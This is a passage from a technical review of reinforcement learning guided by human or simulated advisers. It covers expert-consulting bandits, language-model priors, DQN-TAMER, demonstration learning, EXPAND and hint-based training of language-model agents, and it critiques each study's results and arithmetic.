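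The width matters because it limits how far the weights move during training. After $t$ rounds, the weights of a network of width $m$ are at most $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$ from their random starting values, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving. With $\lambda=1$ and a width of $10^{28}$, that limit is two trillionths after 10,000 rounds. Over so short a distance, the network is almost exactly a weighted sum of fixed features, the gradients at the random start, so the proof can use the theory of linear bandits. The theorem therefore describes a network that hardly changes its features. Real networks do seem to change theirs, and to perform better as a result. When Zhou and colleagues ran a variant that keeps the starting gradients as its features, it did worse than NeuralUCB.

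So the bound doesn't show which features a trained network uses. Regret depends only on the options the agent picked and their expected rewards, so two networks that pick the same options by different rules have the same regret, like the robots that avoided blue squares or the left wall. The proof doesn't single out one of the rules either, because it requires only that some set of weights reproduce the rewards of the options at hand. Zhou and colleagues note that these weights are not a "ground truth parameter" but a device for the analysis.

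## Simulation experiments with guided bandits

Bandits are the easiest guided agents to simulate. The experimenter takes a dataset that contains the right answers and hides them from the bandit. A program with access to the answers simulates the adviser, at an error rate the experimenter chooses.

### Asking only when undecided

Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, let a bandit consult an expert only when it is undecided between its options. They measure indecision by the entropy of the agent's choice probabilities,

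$$H(\pi)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks option $a$ in situation $s$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the entropy passes a threshold $\lambda$, the agent asks, and otherwise it acts alone.

Suppose there are two options and the threshold is 0.5 nats. An agent that gives each option a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, so it asks. It stops asking once its probabilities pass about 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the entropy is 0.325. An agent that gives 0.9 to the worse option doesn't ask either, even though it is wrong.

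The threshold also has to suit the number of options. An agent that gives one of 100 options a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.785, so it would still ask at the same threshold. Seraj and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.5 to 9.0. Entropy over $K$ options never exceeds $\ln K$, so if they used natural logarithms, entropy could exceed 9.0 only with more than 8,100 options. Their datasets all have fewer than a thousand labels, so the bandit would never ask at that threshold. This fits their finding that the expert's accuracy hardly mattered at high thresholds.

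The agent can use the expert's answer in two ways. In action recommendation (AR), the expert names one or more options and the agent always takes one of them, choosing at random if there are several. This is action restriction for a single round. In reward manipulation (RM), the agent chooses for itself but loses a fixed amount of reward if the expert did not recommend its choice. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, a correct choice that the expert wrongly rejected would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

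The tests used three labelling datasets, Bibtex, Media Mill and Delicious. The bandit sees an item, picks one label and gets a reward of 1 if that label is among the correct ones. The simulated expert gives a correct answer with a set probability, between 0.2 and 0.9 in the published results. Each error is drawn independently, so the experiments don't cover an expert who makes the same mistake every time.

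Seraj and colleagues used two baselines, EE-Net, a neural bandit with a second network for exploration, and TAMER, a method in which a trainer's feedback supplements the task's reward. Both AR and RM had lower regret than either baseline on all three datasets, and they needed to ask the expert in fewer than 30% of training steps to achieve this. However, the comparison favours the guided bandits because it uses the threshold and expert accuracy that had worked best, and someone with a real expert can't choose the expert's accuracy afterwards.

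Recommendations from a poor expert could greatly reduce reward. On Media Mill, REINFORCE, an algorithm that trains a network's choice probabilities directly, earned a mean reward of 0.087 with recommendations from an expert that was right 30% of the time, and 0.634 when the expert was right 90% of the time. With the penalty, it earned about 0.77 at every level of expert accuracy, so here penalties from a bad expert worked better than recommendations from a good one.

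More surprisingly, recommendations from a more accurate expert sometimes led to less reward. With PPO, another algorithm that trains choice probabilities directly, the bandit earned 0.518 on Delicious with recommendations from the 30% expert and 0.462 with those from the 90% expert. On Bibtex it earned 0.273 and 0.168. The full results cover six algorithms on three datasets, or 18 cases. The bandit earned nothing at any expert accuracy in two cases, and the 90% expert's recommendations led to more reward than the 30% expert's in only eight of the other 16.

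Seraj and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because an agent that always follows an accurate expert tries few other options, while a bad expert's random answers make it try many. The training method may also contribute. REINFORCE and PPO calculate their updates as if the agent's own policy had picked the action, even when the expert picked it. Q-learning is off-policy and doesn't make this assumption. With the 90% expert, recommendations did better in seven of the 16 cases and penalties in nine, which doesn't support Seraj and colleagues' conclusion that recommendations tend to beat penalties when the expert is good.

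They also state a regret bound, which can't be right for recommendations in general. For the rounds with advice, it allows regret on the order of

$$\frac{pT(1-q)}{1-q+\log T}$$

where $p$ is the share of rounds in which the agent asks and $q$ is the expert's accuracy. Suppose the agent asks in 3,000 of 10,000 rounds and the expert is right 80% of the time. The expert then gives about 600 random answers, nearly all of them wrong if there are hundreds of labels, and the agent follows every one. The formula gives 64. A constant factor could cover this gap at 10,000 rounds, but if the agent keeps asking at the same rate, the gap grows without limit.

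### Narrowing the search without an adviser

On Delicious, Seraj and colleagues found that recommendations worked best, which they attributed to the expert shortening a long list of labels early in training. A bandit can also shorten the list by itself. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026) proposes a method, TDGE, that copies a human search strategy. In the behavioural experiment that inspired it, people had to work out a customer's taste in food when only two of the foods' attributes mattered. They tended to test one attribute thoroughly before moving on to the next.

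The bandit learns from stored ratings and descriptions, without live human advice. It isn't strictly a guided agent, but it is a useful comparison because it shows how much a better search strategy can achieve without an adviser.

Before training, a clustering program sorts the tags that describe the items into groups of similar meaning, which Zhu and colleagues call dimensions. On MovieLens-20M, a dataset of film ratings, 1,128 tags form 47 dimensions. Three bandits then work in turn in each round:

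1. The dimension bandit scores all 47 dimensions for the current user and keeps the best five.
2. The feature bandit scores the tags in those five dimensions and keeps the best ten.
3. The program ranks the films that have at least one of these tags and keeps the top ten. The item bandit recommends one of them.

To rank a film, the program multiplies the score of each selected tag by the tag's relevance to the film and adds up the products. Suppose "space" scores 0.8 and "robots" 0.6, and a film's relevance is 0.9 for "space" and 0.5 for "robots", so its total is $0.72+0.30=1.02$. If the user gives it four stars out of five, the reward is 0.8, and all three bandits learn from it. The item bandit counts the reward in full. The feature bandit weights it by 0.9 for "space" and 0.5 for "robots", and the dimension bandit weights it by 0.9 if both tags belong to the same dimension. The rating therefore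 also affects which other films about space the user will see.

Zhu and colleagues added TDGE to NeuralUCB, neural Thompson sampling (NeuralTS) and LinUCB, which predicts reward as a weighted sum of features. Their neural bandits compute uncertainty from the last hidden layer instead of the full gradient. Besides films, they used music listening records from Last.fm and beauty product ratings from Amazon. The table gives total regret after 10,000 rounds, averaged over five runs.

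| Dataset | Bandit | Regret without TDGE | Regret with TDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-20M | LinUCB | 2,300 | 1,573 |
| MovieLens-20M | NeuralUCB | 2,418 | 1,669 |
| MovieLens-20M | NeuralTS | 2,418 | 1,706 |
| Last.fm | LinUCB | 2,438 | 2,453 |
| Last.fm | NeuralUCB | 2,233 | 1,961 |
| Last.fm | NeuralTS | 2,234 | 1,975 |
| Amazon | LinUCB | 1,314 | 1,304 |
| Amazon | NeuralUCB | 1,246 | 1,170 |
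| Amazon | NeuralTS | 1,233 | 1,178 |

Seven of the nine differences are statistically significant; the exceptions are LinUCB on Last.fm and Amazon. TDGE also helped with new users. On MovieLens, it lowered NeuralUCB's average regret on a new user's tenth recommendation from 0.239 to 0.060.

Much of the gain comes from how the item bandit's candidates are selected. Every version chooses from at most ten items per round. The plain bandits get ten drawn at random from those the user has rated, about 1,000 on MovieLens, while TDGE selects its ten by tag. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and count the selection as part of the method. In a control experiment, they removed the dimension bandit and gave the feature bandit 50 random tags each round. NeuralUCB's regret on MovieLens was then 2,059, so selection by tag accounts for about half of the improvement and the dimensions for the rest.

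### Option names as unintended advice

Option names don't affect an ordinary bandit algorithm, but they can have a large effect on a language model. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had language models play a bandit game with three options, worth 75, 50 and 25 points on average, and varied the names. Some names were meaningless codes. Others implied a ranking, such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or, in a farming version, "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". In the helpful condition, the best option had the best name. In the misleading condition, the best and worst options swapped names.

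Scaled regret is 0 for always choosing the best option and 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard upper-confidence algorithm that doesn't use the names, scored 0.15. When the task was to recommend clothes and the names gave an explicit ranking, Qwen3-32B scored 0.01 with helpful names, 0.90 with misleading ones and 0.16 with codes. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.00 with helpful ranked names and 1.00 with misleading ones. In the misleading case it chose the worst option on every turn, although the rewards had no noise and a single try of either other option would have earned more. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly matched UCB1, but its score went from 0.07 to 0.56 on the clothing task when the names drew on general knowledge.

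Informative names made the models try fewer different options, which avoided wasted trials when the names were right but kept the models from finding better options when the names were wrong. OLMo explored little even when the names were codes, so informative names mainly determine which option it gets stuck on. With codes, it scored 0.47 on the clothing task, close to the 0.5 that an agent would average by picking one option at random and never changing.

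Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and they caution that conclusive statistical claims need more runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.01 versus 0.90, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between models and tasks.

Changing the instructions can restore some exploration. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, lowered regret by telling models to find out which option was best rather than to choose the best one. Austin and colleagues added a warning that names might mislead and an instruction to explore. These additions usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, so choosing the right instructions requires already knowing whether the names are reliable.

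### Starting from a language model's guesses

A language model's associations can also give an ordinary bandit a starting point, which the bandit then corrects from experience. In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) asked a language model which of two options various invented users would prefer, and trained LinUCB on the answers before its first interaction with a user. This reduced early regret by 14–17% in a task with simulated charity donors and by 19–20% on data from a survey of real people.

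In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how many of the language model's answers can be wrong before such a start stops helping. They used three surveys, about vaccines, immigration and holiday destinations, and reversed a share of the model's answers before training. Where the model's preferences broadly matched people's, the start still helped with up to about 30% of the answers reversed. The advantage was gone at around 40%, and beyond 50% the bandit did worse than one that started from scratch.

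At 40% the answers still contain some information but no longer help, probably because LinUCB's bonus shrinks with every training example, real or invented. A bandit trained on thousands of unreliable answers therefore starts with poor predictions and a small bonus, and explores too little to correct the predictions quickly. Replacing answers with random ones did less harm than reversing them, as expected, because with two options a random answer matches the original half the time.

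Bayley and colleagues also found tasks in which the language model's preferences differed systematically from people's. On these tasks, starting the bandit from the model's answers could increase regret even when none were reversed. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports a 19% reduction in regret on news recommendation with prompts written for the task, while generic prompts made the bandit perform worse than one without a language model.

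A test on real users gave more modest results than these simulations. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, used a Thompson sampling bandit to choose which reader comments to show on a webcomic platform. The language model GPT-4.1 estimated each comment's appeal in advance, and the bandit gave that estimate as much weight as data from 40 views. For one group of users, the estimates were adjusted for the reader's gender, and for another, for how well a comment conveyed what was distinctive about the comic. A third group got a bandit without estimates. Each group had about 595,000 users.

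Over four weeks, the gender version raised the click rate by 1.48%, which was not statistically significant, and the content version lowered it by a statistically significant 5.68%. Both versions helped most on comments with 10 to 49 earlier views, where the gender version raised the click rate by 9.51% and the content version by 7.76%. For comments with 200 views or more, the gender version still raised the click rate by 3.07%, while the content version lowered it by 4.16%.

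### What regret curves leave out

Regret curves show how fast a bandit improved, but not how much of its current behaviour comes from the advice. We can calculate this for the webcomic bandit of Lee and colleagues. Suppose the language model predicts that 30% of readers will click on a comment. The bandit starts with a count of 13 clicks and 29 views without a click, which is 12 and 28 plus one each. After 200 real views with four clicks, it estimates the click rate at 17 out of 242, or 7%. Lee and colleagues' formula for the weight of the prior after $n$ views, $40/(40+n)$, gives only 17%. Yet 13 of the 17 clicks in the count are imaginary, because the prediction was so much higher than the real rate of 2%. A gap this large is realistic, since the prompt placed typical comments between 10% and 30%, while the actual click rate in the control group was 1.8%. The influence of advice can also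 be tracked in EXP4, which keeps one weight per adviser.

A neural bandit has no such record. NeuralUCB's score is the sum of a predicted reward and a bonus, but advice can affect both. If an expert recommends the same option 99 times and the bandit follows the advice, the resulting rewards change the same network weights as rewards from the bandit's own choices would. In the one-weight example, the bonus also falls to a tenth of its starting value, just as it would if the bandit had chosen the option 99 times without advice.

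Under reward manipulation, the predicted reward includes the penalty. A prediction of 0.6 can belong to an option that yields 0.6 on average without penalties, or to one that always yields 1 but brings a penalty of 0.5 in 80% of rounds. If the expert leaves, the penalties stop, and the bandit will underestimate the second option until it has tried that option often enough to correct the prediction.

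## Simulation experiments with guided deep Q-networks

While a bandit that follows one bad recommendation loses one round's reward, a deep Q-network can end up in a state it would not otherwise have visited, store what happens there and train on it repeatedly. Good advice affects the training data in the same way. How much advice helps depends on where it enters the agent and on what the agent does when the advice is wrong.

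### Counting approvals

Policy shaping started with agents much simpler than DQNs. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treated each "good" or "bad" from a trainer as evidence about which action is right, instead of as a reward. Suppose the trainer judges correctly with probability $C$, independently each time, and has approved an action $\Delta$ more times than disapproved it. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right:

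$$p=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If feedback is 80% reliable and there are two more approvals than disapprovals, $p$ is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 0.94. Each disapproval cancels one approval, so twelve approvals and ten disapprovals give the same $p$ as two approvals and no disapprovals.

The agent multiplies these probabilities by its own. Suppose exactly one of two actions is right, and the agent's own estimates give the approved action a probability of 0.3. After the two approvals, the agent takes that action with probability 0.87.

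Because the calculation assumes independent errors, $p$ reaches 0.999 if the trainer misunderstands the task and approves the same wrong action five times. The agent also needs an accurate value of $C$. If $C$ is set to 0.8 but the trainer is pressing buttons at random, two chance approvals still raise $p$ to 0.94.

A more basic problem for a DQN is that the same screen hardly ever appears twice, so most counts would stay at zero or one. The agent therefore needs a way to generalize feedback from one screen to similar ones.

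### A network that predicts approval

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, gave this job to a second network. It learns a function $H(s,a)$ that predicts the feedback, $+1$ or $-1$, that a person would give for action $a$ in state $s$. An ordinary DQN learns $Q(s,a)$ from the task's reward alongside it, and the agent takes the action with the highest

$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

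The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks towards zero at every step. If it starts at zero, the agent is a plain DQN. If $\alpha_q$ is zero instead, the agent is Deep TAMER, an earlier method that learns from feedback alone. PIES, a later method whose weight on advice also fades, has the same structure, but its second function adds up future approval, whereas $H$ predicts only the next signal.

The simulated observer in these experiments has some human weaknesses. It gives only binary signals, misses some moves, leaves after a set number of steps and often reacts late. Its signal arrives at once in 30% of cases, one step later in 60% and two steps later in 10%. The agent isn't given these probabilities and treats all three delays as equally likely.

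Delayed feedback can be worse than no feedback. Suppose an agent in a maze alternates between a good move and a bad one, and credits every signal to its latest move. A signal that arrives one step late is then credited to a move of the opposite kind, so 60% of the labels are wrong. Arakawa and colleagues found that delayed feedback could have an entirely negative effect on existing algorithms that ignored the delay.

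DQN-TAMER credits each signal to several recent moves. In the alternating example, this raises the share of correct labels only from 40% to 47%. When good and bad moves follow no such pattern, the wrong labels tend to average out, leaving the correct one.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the agents in an 8-by-8 maze and in Taxi, a 5-by-5 grid where the agent must pick up and deliver a passenger. They averaged 30 runs per setting, leaving out the extremes. DQN-TAMER learned faster and ended up performing better than a DQN, Deep TAMER or a DQN with the feedback simply added to its reward. The amount of missing feedback significantly affected learning. When the observer left early, the older algorithms got worse, while DQN-TAMER maintained its performance, as one would expect of an agent that can still learn from a task reward. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*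 (2021), a survey, describes the overall improvement as slight.

### Deciding whether to listen

PIES fades the weight on advice on a fixed schedule. Satsangi and Behboudian instead used a two-option bandit, which selects at the start of each episode whether the agent follows its own values or the values it has learned from the advice. The bandit's reward is the episode's return.

An ordinary bandit algorithm does this badly because the agent's own policy is still improving. Satsangi and Behboudian isolated the problem in a test without a reinforcement learning agent. The bandit algorithm has 1,000 pulls, divided between two options, and receives rewards with added noise. One option represents the expert, and its average reward stays at 0.5. The other represents the learner, and its average reward starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each pull until it reaches a ceiling of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75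 or 0.95.

With a ceiling of 0.95, the learner would earn about 904 if pulled throughout the run, against 500 for the expert. It earns about 45 over its first 95 pulls, when the expert would have earned 47.5, and after that it earns 0.45 more per pull than the expert. Its average stays below the expert's 0.5 until it has had about 102 pulls. An epsilon-greedy bandit with $\varepsilon=0.1$ that prefers the expert would pull the learner only about 50 times in the whole run, and in the experiment the epsilon-greedy bandit did stay with the expert.

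Their own algorithm, UPIES, fits a small neural network to each option's past rewards and extrapolates. The network's weights can't be negative, so the predicted curve can't fall. UPIES picked the right option at all four ceilings. It earned least when the learner's ceiling was 0.25, because it kept trying the learner until it could predict with confidence that the learner's rewards wouldn't improve. Without the restriction on the weights, a few low rewards in a row by chance could make the network predict a decline, and total reward varied widely between runs.

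They then tried three kinds of advice on a 20-by-20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal. Good advice praised moves towards the goal, adversarial advice praised the opposite moves, and "friendly but sub-optimal" advice led to a nearer exit worth only 5. With good advice, UPIES learned faster than an unadvised agent, and it recovered quickly from adversarial advice. The friendly advice trapped the epsilon-greedy version because it produced decent returns from the start. An agent that judges advice by its results can therefore detect hostile advice more easily than mediocre advice. Even with the friendly advice, UPIES found the better goal almost as quickly as an unadvised agent.

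These grid agents used tables, but Satsangi and Behboudian also tested DQNs on balancing a pole and on the video game Pong, with a trained DQN as the adviser. In both tasks, agents using UPIES needed fewer episodes than unadvised agents. The advice was always good, so these experiments don't test UPIES's protection against bad advice. That protection also assumes that an agent's expected return never falls during training, which is often false for DQNs.

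### Ruling actions out

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between the agent and its environment. A person writes a rule once, and the program blocks any action the rule forbids in the current state. The program doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the same rule works for a tabular agent and a DQN.

The hard part is to write a rule that never removes the best action. Suppose a person can estimate the value of every action to within an error of $\beta$. Then it is safe to remove any action $a$ for which

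$$Q_H(s,a)<\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-2\beta$$

where $Q_H$ is the person's estimate. The removed action could be worth up to $\beta$ more than the person thinks, and the favourite up to $\beta$ less, but the favourite would still be ahead. If the estimates are 6, 5 and 1 and $\beta$ is 2, the rule removes only the third action. With $\beta=3$ it removes nothing. A person with a vague idea of the task can thus rule out disasters, but can't safely choose between reasonable options.

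Blocking an action doesn't stop it from affecting a DQN's learning, because the maximum in the update's target still includes the network's untested value for it. The programmer can prevent this by leaving blocked actions out of the maximum as well. The network then learns correct values for the restricted task, but its values for the blocked actions remain untested. If someone later removes the rule and one of those values happens to be the highest, the agent will take the action that the person wanted to prevent.

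### Handing over whole episodes

A rough idea of the task can also take the form of a complete but poor policy. In *Learning Control for Air Hockey Striking using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taitler and Shimkin (2017) trained a DQN in simulation to hit a resting air hockey puck into the opponent's goal. The network receives eight numbers, the positions and velocities of the puck and mallet, and chooses one of 25 accelerations. There is a small penalty for each time step, and all other reward comes at the end, for hitting the puck and for the puck's speed and accuracy.

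Single random actions explore poorly here, because a heavy mallet hardly reacts to one brief push. The guidance policy instead steers the mallet towards the puck as fast as it can. With $p$ and $v$ as the mallet's position and velocity and $p_{\text{puck}}$ as the puck's position, it applies the acceleration

$$a=a_{\max}\frac{v^*-v}{\lVert v^*-v\rVert},\qquad v^*=v_{\max}\frac{p_{\text{puck}}-p}{\lVert p_{\text{puck}}-p\rVert}$$

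and the agent uses the nearest of its 25 actions. This policy hits the puck but doesn't aim, so it scores only if the puck happens to lie between the mallet and the goal.

Before each episode, the program gives the guidance policy control of the whole episode with probability 0.1. It stores the results in the replay buffer like any others, and the DQN can learn from them because it is off-policy. Controlling the whole episode matters because if the policy instead took over each step with probability 0.1, the chance of ten guided steps in a row would be one in ten billion.

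Taitler and Shimkin compared their guided DQN with a double DQN, which reduces overestimated values by using the current network to choose the next action and the target network to evaluate it. At two of the three update speeds they tried, the double DQN improved at first and then collapsed. It ended up switching between opposite accelerations, so the mallet effectively stood still until time ran out. UPIES assumes that such a collapse will not happen. The guided DQN learned a near-optimal strike and kept it.

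It is unclear how much of this was due to the guidance. The guided DQN also explored with noise that pushes in a similar direction for several steps, and it waited 20% longer before each refresh of the target network, so the interval was about six times as long after ten refreshes. Taitler and Shimkin credit the longer intervals with preventing the collapse. They didn't test the agent with these two changes but without the guided episodes.

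### Learning from recorded play

Recordings of a person playing the game well can go straight into the replay buffer, but this alone has done little. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) reports that Hosu and Rebedea's agent, which mixed human play into its buffer, did only slightly better than a random agent.

One problem is that a good player shows only good moves, so the maximum in the Q-learning target can again pick up inflated values for actions that the recording never tried. Hester and colleagues therefore add a margin loss for each recorded state:

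$$J_E(Q)=\max_{a}\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the person's action, and $\ell$ is zero for that action and a positive margin for every other. Suppose the margin is 0.8, and the network assigns a value of 2.0 to the person's action and values of 1.9 and 0.5 to two others. Adding the margin gives 2.0, 2.7 and 1.3, so the loss is 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7. The loss is zero only when the value of the person's action exceeds every other by at least 0.8.

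The full loss has four parts,

$$J=J_{DQ}+\lambda_1J_n+\lambda_2J_E+\lambda_3J_{L2}$$

where $J_{DQ}$ is the usual one-step Q-learning loss and $J_n$ is a version that looks ten steps ahead, which carries the effect of a reward back to earlier moves faster. $J_{L2}$ keeps the weights small, so that the network doesn't simply memorise a short recording. The agent first trains on the recordings alone. Then it starts playing and adds its own experience to the buffer, without ever overwriting the recordings. The margin loss applies only to the recorded moves.

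Hester and colleagues tested this on 42 Atari games, with recordings by human players and four runs per game. Over the first million steps, their agent scored higher in 41 games than an advanced DQN trained without recordings, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent also had a higher mean score than pure imitation in 39 games, and in 14 it outperformed the best recording it had learned from.

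The last result is notable because the margin loss has no guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. In every recorded state, it keeps pushing the value of the person's action above the others, even where another action is better according to the reward. The damage is limited because the loss acts directly only on recorded states. In those states, however, the network's output is a compromise between the expected return and the person's choice, so a high value can come from either.

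*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used this algorithm to train agents on a reward function learned from people. In 2026, work on language-model agents still cites it as an example of how to overcome sparse rewards.

### Marking what matters on the screen

A recording of what a person did doesn't show what they were looking at. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents EXPAND, a method in which a trainer labels the agent's action good or bad and explains the label by drawing boxes around the parts of the image that matter for the decision, such as the ball and the paddles in Pong.

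The trainer's verdict directly adjusts the DQN's action values. If the trainer calls an action good but the network gives another a higher value, the loss is the gap between the two values. If the trainer calls the network's highest-valued action bad, the loss pushes that action's value down until it is a set margin below the runner-up's. Like Griffith and colleagues' method, this one treats feedback as a label on an action, but it doesn't count the labels.

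For the boxes, EXPAND makes several copies of the image and blurs everything outside the boxes to different degrees. (The printed formula has the mask the wrong way round and would blur the boxes themselves.) The network has to give the same values for each copy as for the original:

$$L_I=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is the $i$-th of $g$ blurred copies and $|A|$ is the number of actions. If a network assigns "up" a value of 3.0 on the original and 2.2 with the background blurred, it has been using the background, and the loss for that action is 0.8. The verdicts also apply to the blurred copies. The agent needs the boxes only during training and afterwards plays from ordinary screens.

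Guan and colleagues used five tasks: Pong, Asterix, a shortened version of the driving game Enduro, the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and Pixel-Taxi, an image-based version of Taxi. In Pixel-Taxi, they changed the passengers' positions between episodes so that the agent had to recognise the right passenger instead of memorising a location. They used trained networks to generate the verdicts and hand-written programs to draw the boxes.

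In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples. In Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. EXPAND also scored considerably higher than DQN-TAMER in Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the boxes did not help, since an agent that received the same verdicts without them scored just as well.

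How the agent used the boxes mattered as much as having them. One alternative, which trained a second network to predict the boxes and hid the rest of the image, helped only in Pong. Another penalised the DQN when its saliency map, a picture of which parts of the input most affect the output, differed from the boxes. With this penalty, the DQN failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Blurring whole images or cropping them at random didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

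EXPAND again did better in a small trial on Enduro with human trainers, in which each algorithm had three runs of up to 30 minutes. Trainers gave an average of 2,026 verdicts when they also provided boxes and 2,405 when they didn't. The gap was no larger because software proposed the boxes and people only had to correct them.

EXPAND comes closest of these methods to controlling how the agent interprets the guidance. In the wet-floor example, a trainer would draw a box around the blue squares, and the network would have to give the same values when the left wall was blurred. But blurring the wall doesn't hide its position, and the experiments measured scores, not which features the network used.

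### Hints in training, none in the test

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models that act over many steps, for example to repair software. Unlike Q-networks, these agents produce text, and training changes the probability of each piece of text. But as in the 20-step chain, if every attempt fails, they have no success to learn from.

Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, trained Qwen-2.5-72B, a language model, on 817 software repair tasks where automatic tests decide whether a repair works. The training goes as follows:

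1. The agent attempts a task and the tests check the result.
2. If it fails, a teacher writes a hint with a short plan, an explanation of the error and the place in the code that needs changing.
3. The agent tries again with the hint.
4. Training raises the probability of successful attempts relative to failed ones on the same task.

The teacher was another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could see the correct repair. Even so, its hints raised the average number of solved training tasks only from 138 to 165.

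The agent received no hints when tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. It solved 9.4% of them on the first attempt before training and 22.4% after. The same training without the hinted attempts gave 19.8%, so the hints account for 2.6 points of the 13-point gain. This difference amounts to 13 problems and could easily be chance, since Da and colleagues give a spread of ±3.6 points for the final score. With 32 attempts per problem, the gap was a little larger, 38.4% against 34.2%.

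When the agent simply imitated successful attempts, including the hinted ones even lowered its score from 20.8% to 16.8%. Da and colleagues suspect that the model became too used to having a hint in its instructions.

*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly. Its method, ACTGUIDE-RL, trains models to answer questions by searching the web, and the guidance is a list of actions that led to the answer. The agent first makes several attempts unaided. The program adds the first $k$ actions to the instructions only if all of these attempts fail, and it looks for the smallest $k$ that leads to a success. For a list of eight actions, it might try four and fail, six and succeed, then five and fail, and so settle on six.

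The next step transfers the success to a model that won't see the list. For each piece of text $z_t$ in a guided attempt, the algorithm calculates

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(z_t\mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_t\mid \text{history},\,g)}$$

where $g$ is the list, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. If the model gave a phrase a probability of 0.5 with the list and would give it 0.02 without, the ratio is 0.04 and the phrase has little influence on the update. A longer list makes such phrases more common, which is one reason to keep it short.

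The table gives the percentage of correct answers, without any list, for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three sets of search questions.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without guidance | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| ACTGUIDE-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| Without the search for the smallest $k$ | 27.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Without waiting for unaided attempts to fail | 24.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 |
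| Without the transfer step | 22.3 | 21.8 | 21.0 |
| With 20% irrelevant actions in the lists | 29.1 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

These gains are much larger than those from Da and colleagues' hints. The gains were smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 36.9% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 42.5% to 46.8% on WebWalkerQA. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which guidance helps most where unaided attempts rarely succeed.

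On GAIA, guidance without the waiting rule or without the transfer step gave slightly worse results than no guidance at all. The lists were the same, so the difference came entirely from when the agent received them and how it learned from them. Irrelevant actions did no clear harm at 10%, and at 20% they lowered all three scores but left them above those of unguided training. Irrelevant actions are a mild kind of error, though, and Ji and colleagues didn't test lists that lead to a wrong answer.

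### What a simulated adviser leaves out

Researchers have good reasons to use programs as advisers. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) rates human guides as expensive and unavailable in many states, while a search program can advise in any state at moderate cost. A program also gives the same answers to every algorithm, and the experimenter can change its delay while keeping everything else fixed. Thirty runs per setting, as in the DQN-TAMER experiments, would be hard to do with people. Such experiments are good evidence about the algorithm. They can show, for instance, that a one-step delay is enough to ruin a method.

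These simulations are weak evidence about how much a real adviser would help. The simulated observer in the maze approves any move that reduces the distance to the goal, measured in squares across and up, and disapproves of all others. It therefore punishes the correct move whenever a wall forces a detour away from the goal. A person looking at the maze would see the wall. The teacher in *Agent-RLVR*, by contrast, knows more than a person helping with a new problem would, because it has seen the correct repair.

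*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* lists three ways in which human feedback differs from simulated feedback. It tends to be too positive, it depends on how well the agent currently plays, and it changes over time. Each difference can break an algorithm that works in simulation. For example, suppose a lenient trainer approves 60% of wrong moves. Ten judgments of the same wrong move would then include about six approvals and four disapprovals. With reliability still set to 80%, the policy-shaping formula would give that move a 94% chance of being right.

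DQN-TAMER has a problem when a trainer's standards change. A trainer may praise a clumsy move in the first hour because it is better than anything the agent did before, then criticise the same move in the third hour. DQN-TAMER stores all feedback and keeps training on it, so the early praise continues to raise its prediction of the trainer's feedback for that move after the trainer has changed their mind.

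## Experiments with people as advisers

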